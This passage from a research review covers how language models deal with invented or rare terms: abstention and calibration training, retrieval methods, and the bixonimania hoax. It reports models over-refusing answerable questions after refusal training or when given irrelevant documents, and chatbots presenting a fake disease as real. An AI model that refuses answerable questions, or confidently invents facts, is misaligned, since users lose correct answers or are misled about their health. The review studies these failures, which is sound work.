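*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that the result can depend sharply on the size of the penalty. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. At the start, the model got 70.1% of the problems it attempted right, so answering would score the same on average as saying "I don't know" at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34 points.

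With penalties below that value, the model abstained on only 1% to 3% of new problems after 100 training steps. At four times that value, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had originally solved in all eight attempts. Each abstention on those easy problems lost it nearly a full point. The model probably learned that abstaining was better on average before it learned which problems to abstain on. Its training samples then no longer contained answers, so there were no right answers to reward.

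A model may also never abstain during training, which leaves no abstentions to reinforce. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that if every sampled response is an answer, penalizing errors more heavily relative to abstention may not change how the samples compare with one another.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models to search for answers. When training started from scratch, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led to refusals on 99.9% of questions, whereas the much larger bonus in TruthRL raised abstention to 33.7%. One likely reason is that a model that has not yet learned to search rarely finds the right answer, so a small guaranteed reward is higher than the average reward for trying.

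### Training models to state their confidence

The main results for Brier-type rewards come from Damani and colleagues and from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Wu and colleagues first stated a confidence threshold in each prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when the threshold was zero. They then averaged the reward over all possible thresholds, which produces the same formula as RLCR.

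In the table, "before" means the same model trained with an ordinary reward for right answers, except in the SimpleQA row, where it means the model without this training. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Model and training data | Test | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | Six other question sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 |
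| Qwen3 4B, maths | BeyondAIME (hard maths) | 36.1% → 39.5% | 56 → 18 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 6.2% → 5.8% | 82 → 46 |

Accuracy barely fell, and calibration improved even on subjects outside the training data. However, the AUROC on HotpotQA after RLCR was only 0.69, so a confidence threshold would still let through many wrong answers or hold back many right ones.

Calibration learned on maths transfers only partly to factual questions, though Wu and colleagues describe it as a transferable skill. If the maths-trained model abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would choose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of SimpleQA questions, up from 14% before training. But always abstaining would be the correct choice on about 94%, because the model gets so few answers right. Its calibration error is similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's (45 points) but higher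 than Grok 4's (31 points), although Wu and colleagues describe it in their summary as on a par with both.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets similar benefits from fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, then assigns a probability to each possible confidence level from 0% to 100%. Training penalizes the model by the average Brier score over those levels, weighted by their probabilities. After training on HotpotQA, the average calibration error over five question sets, four of them new to the model, fell from 28 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 38 to 29 for Qwen2.5 7B.

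Newer methods build on these. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* criticises three-way rewards for building in a single attitude to risk. It proposes RLEC, which trains a model to adjust its abstentions to a target stated in the prompt.

### Does the habit transfer to invented terms?

Zhang and colleagues used R-Tuning to train small models from 2023 on ordinary questions. The trained models refused 96% to 99% of questions about non-existent concepts and 87% to 97% of questions that contradict common sense. The comparison models refused 1% to 24%, although their prompts allowed them to refuse.

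The comparison probably makes R-Tuning look better than it is. The model normally writes an answer first, and a follow-up question then prompts it to say whether it is sure. A "refusal" may therefore come after a made-up definition, which a chatbot would have to hide from the user. The test also contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that said it was unsure about everything would have scored 100%.

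*Stick to What You Know* (2026) used a fairer test, UnknownBench, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. One part asks about plausible concepts built from invented words, another uses false premises, and a third replaces nouns in real questions with invented ones. The study compared ways of matching fine-tuning data to what a model has already learned. The results suggest that when a model refuses more of the unanswerable questions, it also tends to refuse more of the answerable ones. A method called Recall Rewrite had the best combined score on all three parts.

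Among the reinforcement learning methods, TruthRL transferred well to other sets of factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama's wrong answers without search fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its accuracy stayed at about 44%. But the evaluations of TruthRL, RLCR, Wu and colleagues' method and ConfTuner do not include a set of invented terms. Transfer to invented terms is plausible, because many models already have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, and training could strengthen the link between that signal and abstention. Running the trained models on PhantomBench and on an equal number of rare real terms would be an easy test.

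False premises about familiar things should be harder to catch, since they contain no unfamiliar name to trigger abstention. The results in *TIAR* (2026) fit this. It scored abstention from 0 to 100, penalising both missed and unnecessary abstentions. After R-Tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.7 on questions whose answers are unknown, but only 56.0 on false premises, the lowest of six categories.

Any training on invented terms would also have to avoid encouraging the false denials described earlier.

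### Has the model only learned a style?

A model might learn to refuse certain kinds of question without linking refusal to its own ignorance. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers trained a model of about GPT-2's size to refuse questions about some of six kinds of fact. It did not extend the refusals to the other kinds. Larger models may generalise better, but the result is a reason to test them on subjects that their refusal training didn't cover.

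R-Tuning failed in this way in Wei and colleagues' tests. After R-Tuning on CRAG, a model refused 91.3% of school maths problems and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% before training. But fine-tuning on CRAG without any refusals also reduced its accuracy, to 16.3%. The fine-tuning had apparently removed most of the model's maths ability, so many of the refusals may have been justified. TruthRL avoided both problems, with the model solving 84.6% and abstaining on 2.7%.

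Wei and colleagues argue that their model has learned to recognize what it does not know. On a subset of difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest wrongly. Together with the small loss of right answers, this is decent evidence that the model abstains selectively on questions like those in its training data.

### Is training better than an instruction?

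A developer can also tell the model to abstain when it is unsure, which takes almost no effort. Terven and colleagues compared this with training, using Qwen3-14B. They told the model to answer only if its confidence was above 65% or 85%, and tested it on TriviaQA. The table shows results as shares of all questions, calculated from the published rates and averaged over the two thresholds.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
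|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% |
| Separate selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The selector is a second copy of the model, trained to judge whether a draft answer is right. Using it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than reinforcement learning did, and it was cheaper to train. The instruction alone left far too many errors to meet these thresholds, but both training methods reduced the number of right answers, reinforcement learning by more than half and the selector by about 40%. A user who can easily check answers might well prefer the untrained model.

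Reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, and the differences between its four versions were inconclusive. Automatic grading overcounted errors because it required an exact match with a reference answer. A human-reviewed check of 150 selected responses found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. On NQ-Open, a different question set, no method scored better than always abstaining.

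Damani and colleagues also found that training worked better than prompting. Prompting an ordinary reasoning model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points, while the model trained with RLCR had an error of 3 points. The RLCR model's responses were much longer, at 249 tokens instead of 92, but leaving out the written analysis cut them to 113 tokens, with an error of 9 points.

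These models are all fairly small, and stronger ones may respond better to instructions, as GPT-5 did to the one-line warning about medical details. *I-CALM* (2026) proposes a more elaborate prompt that asks for the model's confidence, states how answering and abstaining will be scored, and encourages truthfulness. A fair test on a current leading model would compare training against this kind of prompt as well as against no instruction.

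### Who rewards abstention?

Developers have less reason to use this training if it makes their models look worse. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with retrieved documents, the model trained with the two-way reward answered 60.3% of questions correctly, and the model trained with the three-way reward answered 56.6% correctly. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank the first model higher, although it guesses more. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, as in the net score on AA-Omniscience, the second model would score higher, at 37.2 to 20.8.

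The experiments graded responses against reference answers, so they can't show whether users would prefer a model that abstains on 45% of their questions. If developers train on users' ratings, they could easily reward a fluent made-up definition more than an honest "I don't recognise this term".

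## Looking the term up: search and retrieval

When a model abstains, the user still doesn't learn what the unfamiliar term means. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply the missing information by fetching documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. This helps most with rare and recent terms. It helps much less when the documents don't contain the answer, and if the search finds a false definition, the model may well repeat it.

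### Deciding to search and writing the query

*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) tests search systems on thousands of questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" A user might ask that question of a chatbot that learned almost nothing about Furset in training.

The chatbot first has to decide whether to search, and in many products the model does this by generating either a search request or an answer. This decision has the same weakness as a refusal, because the model will answer from memory if "Furset was born in" is more probable than a search request. A model is especially unlikely to look up a term like "blue freeze", which doesn't seem unfamiliar.

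Columbia Journalism Review describes chatbots as inconsistent about when they search, even though every major platform now advertises web access. According to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*, the marketing software company Semrush found that ChatGPT searched the web on 34.5% of queries in February 2026, down from 46% in late 2024. The drop isn't necessarily a bad sign, since some tasks, such as shortening an email, don't need a search.

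Products also differ widely in how many external sources they use. In a comparison that The Decoder reports, a GPT model with an optional search tool averaged 0.4 external sources per answer, so at least 60% of its answers used none. Google's AI Overviews and Gemini averaged more than eight.

If the model searches, it has to write a query, such as "Arve Furset birthplace". It should copy the unfamiliar word exactly. A model that "corrects" Furset to a more common surname will find facts about someone else, and its answer will be wrong even though it is well sourced. For old words with new senses, the query also needs some context. For example, "ice" can now mean to block an electric car charging space with a petrol car. A search for "ice" alone will hardly ever find that sense, but a search for "ice electric car charging space" might.

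### Matching exact words and matching embeddings

The search software then compares the query with a collection of passages. The older method looks for exact words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives each word in the query a weight based on how rare the word is:

$$\text{weight} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word. A passage's score is the sum of the weights of the query words it contains, adjusted for how often they occur and how long the passage is.

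Suppose the collection is Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages, and "Furset" occurs in three of them and "born" in a million. "Furset" has a weight of 15.6 and "born" a weight of 3.0, so a passage that mentions Furset will easily outrank the many that match only on "born".

The newer method, embedding search, uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of several hundred numbers. This is an embedding of the whole question or passage, where the embeddings described earlier each represented one token. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

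$$\text{score} = \sum_i q_i\, p_i$$

where $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the numbers for the question and the passage. The network learns to give high scores to questions and passages that belong together, so it can match "place of birth" with "born in", which BM25 can't.

However, this method has to compress a whole passage into one short list of numbers. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) compares this compression to a filter that keeps the general meaning but blurs the exact wording. Searches for rare names or serial numbers then return plausible-looking passages about something else. If "Furset" was not in the network's training data, the pieces of the name may still suggest a Scandinavian man, which puts the question close to passages about where other Scandinavian men were born.

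Similarity search always finds a nearest passage, even if the collection contains nothing about Furset. A developer can require a minimum similarity score, but a passage about something similar may still pass. Exact matching can at least establish whether the word "Furset" occurs anywhere in the collection.

Sciavolino and colleagues measured the difference with EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from Wikidata facts. It has 24 types of question, with up to 1,000 facts used for each type. They compared BM25 with DPR, an embedding system trained on Natural Questions. The table shows the share of questions for which the 20 highest-ranked passages included the answer.

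| Questions | Embedding search | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| "Where was [name] born?" | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| "Who is [name] married to?" | 35.6% | 89.7% |

DPR did well on the most common names and got rapidly worse as names became rarer, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity.

Unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers trained DPR further on birthplace questions about other people, whose names shared no tokens with those in the test, and its accuracy on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%. Retraining only the passage encoder raised it to 72.8%. Before this training, the embeddings of birthplace passages lay close together, which made it hard to pick out the one about the right person.

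*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* calls the weakness intrinsic to embedding search, which seems too strong given that result. But the extra training also lowered DPR's accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and a developer can't train for every type of question in advance.

It is easier to run both searches and combine the scores. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), embedding search found the answer for 56.6% of the questions in EntityQuestions, BM25 for 70.8%, and the two together for 73.3%. An ordinary embedding model combined with one trained to imitate exact matching did slightly better, at 74.0%.

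*With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that embedding search still misses some rare entities, so retrieval alone doesn't close the gap between rare and common ones. It proposes estimating in advance which entities a search will miss and repairing the index for them. Exact matching can miss terms too, since a single typo in "Furset" prevents a match.

### From passages to an answer

The system next chooses which passages to give the model. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) report in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that longer retrieved text makes it easier to include the right information, but also brings in irrelevant material that makes answers worse. For an unfamiliar term, a sensible first filter is to keep passages that contain the term or a known variant and drop those that are only about similar things.

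The model then writes an answer, ideally linking each claim to the passage that supports it so that a user or a second program can check the links. The model can still add details that it remembers or makes up. For example, it might take Furset's birthplace from the passage but make up the birth year.

### PopQA and searching only when needed

The classic evidence that retrieval helps with rare terms comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022). Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities in Wikidata, and measured each entity's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Without retrieval, GPT-3 correctly answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, and a model with 20 billion parameters answered 16%. A model with just 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on those questions when given a Wikipedia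 passage.

Retrieval also made some answers worse. The table divides all the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 answered correctly from memory and whether it answered correctly with one retrieved passage.

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

The retrieved passage corrected 17% of the answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong. It contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it helped, but in only 14% of the cases where it did harm. On questions about popular entities, GPT-3 did about as well or better when it answered from memory.

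Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive retrieval, in which the system searches only if the entity's popularity is below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of question. The most accurate version used a web-style search of Wikipedia for less popular entities and had GPT-3 write its own background passage from memory for the rest. It answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Skipping unnecessary searches could also halve the cost of using GPT-3.

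All these models are obsolete, and a current model would answer far more of PopQA correctly from memory. The principle that a retrieved passage helps if it contains something the model doesn't know, and can hurt otherwise, should hold up better than the numbers.

Low popularity is a reasonable trigger for retrieval when the term is a rare name. It would also work for invented names, since a species that doesn't exist has no page views, but it would fail for new senses of common words like "ice", which are already popular. The familiarity features and confidence scores described earlier could be better triggers, if they are reliable enough. The table shows how much a better trigger could help. A system that always chose correctly between GPT-3's memory and the retrieved passage would have been right 51% of the time, compared with 41% for always using the passage.

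### With and without documents

In Wei and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B before any abstention training, giving the model documents raised its accuracy by almost nine percentage points. But wrong answers fell by only one point, because the model also abstained less.

Larger models also abstain less when they have documents. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found the following abstention rates:

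| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Models should abstain less often when the documents contain the answers, and Gemini was not useful when it declined everything. But models may also stop abstaining when the documents don't help.

Some of the clearest comparisons of commercial chatbots with and without live web search are single cases. ChatGPT, for example, denied that Maduro had been captured, but did not repeat the denial when it searched. That news was easy to find, but information often isn't. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes how Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford and Together AI tested six models with web search on questions about the news. The models were weakest at finding the relevant reports.

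None of these comparisons tests the same chatbot with search on and off to measure how often it explains an invented term. PhantomBench's terms would suit such a test.

### Relevant text that doesn't contain the answer

Joren and colleagues call a set of documents "sufficient" for a question if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in them. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error is and how a mistyped address can cause it is highly relevant but insufficient.

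The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort documents on a large scale. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. They then applied it to three question sets, including MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. In MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions came with text that was insufficient to answer them.

When the retrieved text did not contain enough information to answer a question, models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Questions with insufficient text may also be harder than the rest, so the documents may not account for the whole increase. But the increase is very large, and it is consistent with next-token prediction, since a page about 404 errors makes an answer about 404 errors more probable, whether or not the page names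 the laboratory.

Abstaining whenever the judge finds the text insufficient would throw away many right answers, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, needed only one missing step that the text supplied, or guessed well on a yes/no question. Joren and colleagues combined the judge's verdict with the model's stated confidence to predict which answers were wrong. Compared with using confidence alone, this made the share of given answers that were right up to 10 percentage points higher, though it made no difference for Gemma on one question set. They also fine-tuned models to write "I don't know", but the models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

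Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found the opposite error, in which a model can decline to answer a question it could answer from memory. They sampled 16 answers to each question to find which ones a model could answer unaided, then added documents and checked whether it still answered. They chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question in wording and meaning, much like the near matches that a search returns for a name it can't find. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B.

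| Documents in the prompt | Refusals, share of questions it could answer from memory | Right answers and justified refusals, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 42.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 86.3% |

Ten useless documents made the model refuse more than a third of the questions it could have answered. Only about half of its refusals were justified, which is no better than refusing at random, since the model could answer about half of the questions to begin with.

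A single relevant document among the ten more than made up for this. It also made the model's confidence much better calibrated, and raising the number of irrelevant documents from nine to 19 made little difference to calibration. So for short factual questions, finding one good passage seems to matter more than avoiding irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues' finding about long retrieved text suggests that this tolerance for irrelevant text has limits.

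Documents made Joren and colleagues' models abstain less and Zhou and colleagues' model abstain more, but the models started from very different rates. Without documents, Claude and Gemini abstained on most questions, while Qwen refused only 2.7%, so it had little room to refuse less. The documents also differed, since the larger models received a mixture of sufficient and insufficient text and Qwen received ten documents chosen to be useless. In both studies, the documents can override what the model would have done from memory, which can help or harm its responses.

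R-Tuning, the refusal training described earlier, made this over-abstention worse. With ten irrelevant documents, the trained model refused 67.8% of the questions it should have answered. Training it on examples that included irrelevant documents lowered the rate to 27.0%. The researchers then added a rule that checks whether the model is confident without documents and how much its confidence changes when it gets them. With this rule, the rate fell to 17.6%, and 72.9% of all responses were right answers or justified refusals. They tuned and tested the rule for the case where every document is useless, so it may work less well in ordinary use.

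Neither study tested invented terms, and Joren and colleagues left the false-premise questions out of one of their question sets. But the passages that most closely match an invented term are by definition insufficient to answer a question about it. A search for "Penapis lusitanica" may return passages about real species called *lusitanica*, and a model that treats them as evidence could cite real sources in describing an animal that doesn't exist.

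### When the search finds nothing

Jung and Gonen noticed that the latest chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before answering, and that this often helps them abstain on PhantomBench's invented terms. They think the lack of matches probably prompts the model to abstain. These remarks are informal and come without figures, but they are plausible, because a search that finds nothing provides useful evidence about a term that a model wouldn't have when answering from memory.

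They give three reasons why search doesn't settle the matter:

- A rare term may return a few matches, and the model may still hallucinate because it learned so little about the term in training.
- In languages other than English, a search may find too little about real things, so the model abstains when it should answer.
- Many organisations can't let a model search the web, for reasons of privacy, safety or cost. These include hospitals and national security agencies, where errors are especially serious.

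The second reason is really about over-abstention, and it applies in English too, because a product launched this morning may also return nothing.

A model may still explain a term when a search for it finds nothing. Google's AI Overviews explained made-up idioms on pages that also reported no results for the exact wording. Embedding search rarely returns nothing, because it retrieves the nearest passages whether or not they are relevant. A developer who wants the model to take a term's absence into account has to state that absence in the prompt, for example with a line stating that no document contains the exact term.

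### Bixonimania

A search for the invented term "bixonimania" does find documents. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up the disease with her team to see whether chatbots would repeat it. The disease supposedly results from blue light from screens and causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids.

The first blog post about the invented disease appeared in March 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on Medium and, in late April and early May, two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

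Anyone who read the papers should have noticed that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city don't exist. One paper contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up" and describes its 50 participants as made up. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders include the Galactic Triad and the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The condition's name is also a clue, because doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric conditions and this one supposedly affects the eyelids.

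Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name. Others had asked only about eyelid discolouration, which is more worrying because their questions did not presuppose that the disease existed.

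Osmanovic Thunström describes a milder case of the second kind in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. When she described only her symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

People also repeated it. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited one of the fake papers. It appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, so a search could then find a respectable source for the disease. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026.

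*Nature* reported the experiment on 7 April 2026 in "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real". Several chatbots then began giving corrected answers. The preprint server has removed both papers.

The corrections are weak evidence that the chatbots got better at recognising fakes. A search for bixonimania now returns articles about the hoax, so a model only has to summarise them. A fair test would need a new fake disease that nobody has exposed yet.

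### Training data or live search?

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data. Developers train many models on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and she expected the planted texts to end up there. She also mentions that AI systems connect to the internet and take in information in real time. Neither article describes a test that distinguished between the two routes.

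The earliest answers more likely came from live search than from training data. The chatbots were describing bixonimania within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually take months to turn newly collected text into a finished model. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Answers from 2025 or later could have come from search, training data or both.

A third possibility is that a model made up the disease's meaning from the question, as models do with PhantomBench's terms. Gemini's answer is unlikely to be pure invention unless the question mentioned blue light, because it links the disease to blue light, as the planted story does, and the disease's name doesn't suggest that link.

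Researchers could settle this for a particular model by asking it about the disease with search turned off. If the model had a cutoff before March 2024 and still described eyelids and blue light, either the cutoff date would be wrong or the question would be flawed. If it described the disease only with search on, the description would have come from the search results.

How to correct such an error depends on whether it came from live search or from training. When a website removes a fake paper, live search can stop returning it within days. A model that learned about the disease in training keeps that information in its weights until developers change them, although good search results can still override it.

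Retrieval has little built-in protection against this kind of hoax. The fake papers meet Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient text for the question "What causes bixonimania?", because they contain a plausible answer. The definition deliberately allows that answer to be false, since a system has no correct answer to compare it with when a user asks. Exact matching doesn't help either, because it ranks the few pages that contain the word at the top, and in April 2024 the hoaxers had presumably written nearly all of them. False claims about an invented disease don't have to compete with millions of accurate pages, as a false claim about diabetes would.

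A model could still check whether the sources are independent of one another, whether the university exists, and whether any medical reference work lists the disease. In this case, reading the methods section would have been enough.

The case is an anecdote that illustrates how the failure happens. The published accounts don't give the number of questions asked or the share of answers that accepted the disease as real, so they can't establish how often a chatbot would have misled a patient.

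### Glossaries and internal documents

Open web search doesn't help with private terms like "blue freeze", because no public page defines them. The query may also reveal something confidential, such as the code name of an unannounced product.

A curated glossary avoids both problems. Before the model answers, the software checks the question for any term in the glossary, including variants such as "blue-freeze", and adds the matching definition to the prompt. This needs only exact matching, so the software doesn't retrieve definitions of similar terms by mistake. It also works for terms that look familiar, because the lookup doesn't depend on the model detecting that a term is unfamiliar.

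An index of all the company's documents covers far more than a glossary, but it is harder to search. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* gives the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of the server used in "Project X". The project's documents give only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database. A system that searches once will return a partial answer or none. Google's product keeps searching until it has enough text, so it can look up the ID in a second step. Google is describing its own product, but the problem is real, and embedding search handles strings like server IDs badly.

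There is little direct evidence on glossaries, and none of the retrieval studies above compares one with an internal index or the open web on private terms. The closest result is Zhou and colleagues' finding that one relevant document among ten doubled the share of acceptable responses. A glossary can reliably supply that document if someone has written the entry. The tests with made-up words indicate that models can also use a definition in the prompt.

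Glossaries go out of date, and two departments may use the same term differently, so each entry should have an owner, a date and a note of who uses the term. If a term is missing from a nearly complete glossary, its absence suggests that the user has mistyped it or heard it elsewhere. If employees add entries only when they remember to, a missing entry means very little, and the assistant should ask the user where the term came from.

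A company could measure the benefit fairly cheaply by asking the assistant about 100 of the company's own terms, including some that also have a public meaning. It could test each term separately with the glossary, the internal index and web search. Adding 100 invented terms in the same style would show whether the assistant makes up company policy when the lookup fails.
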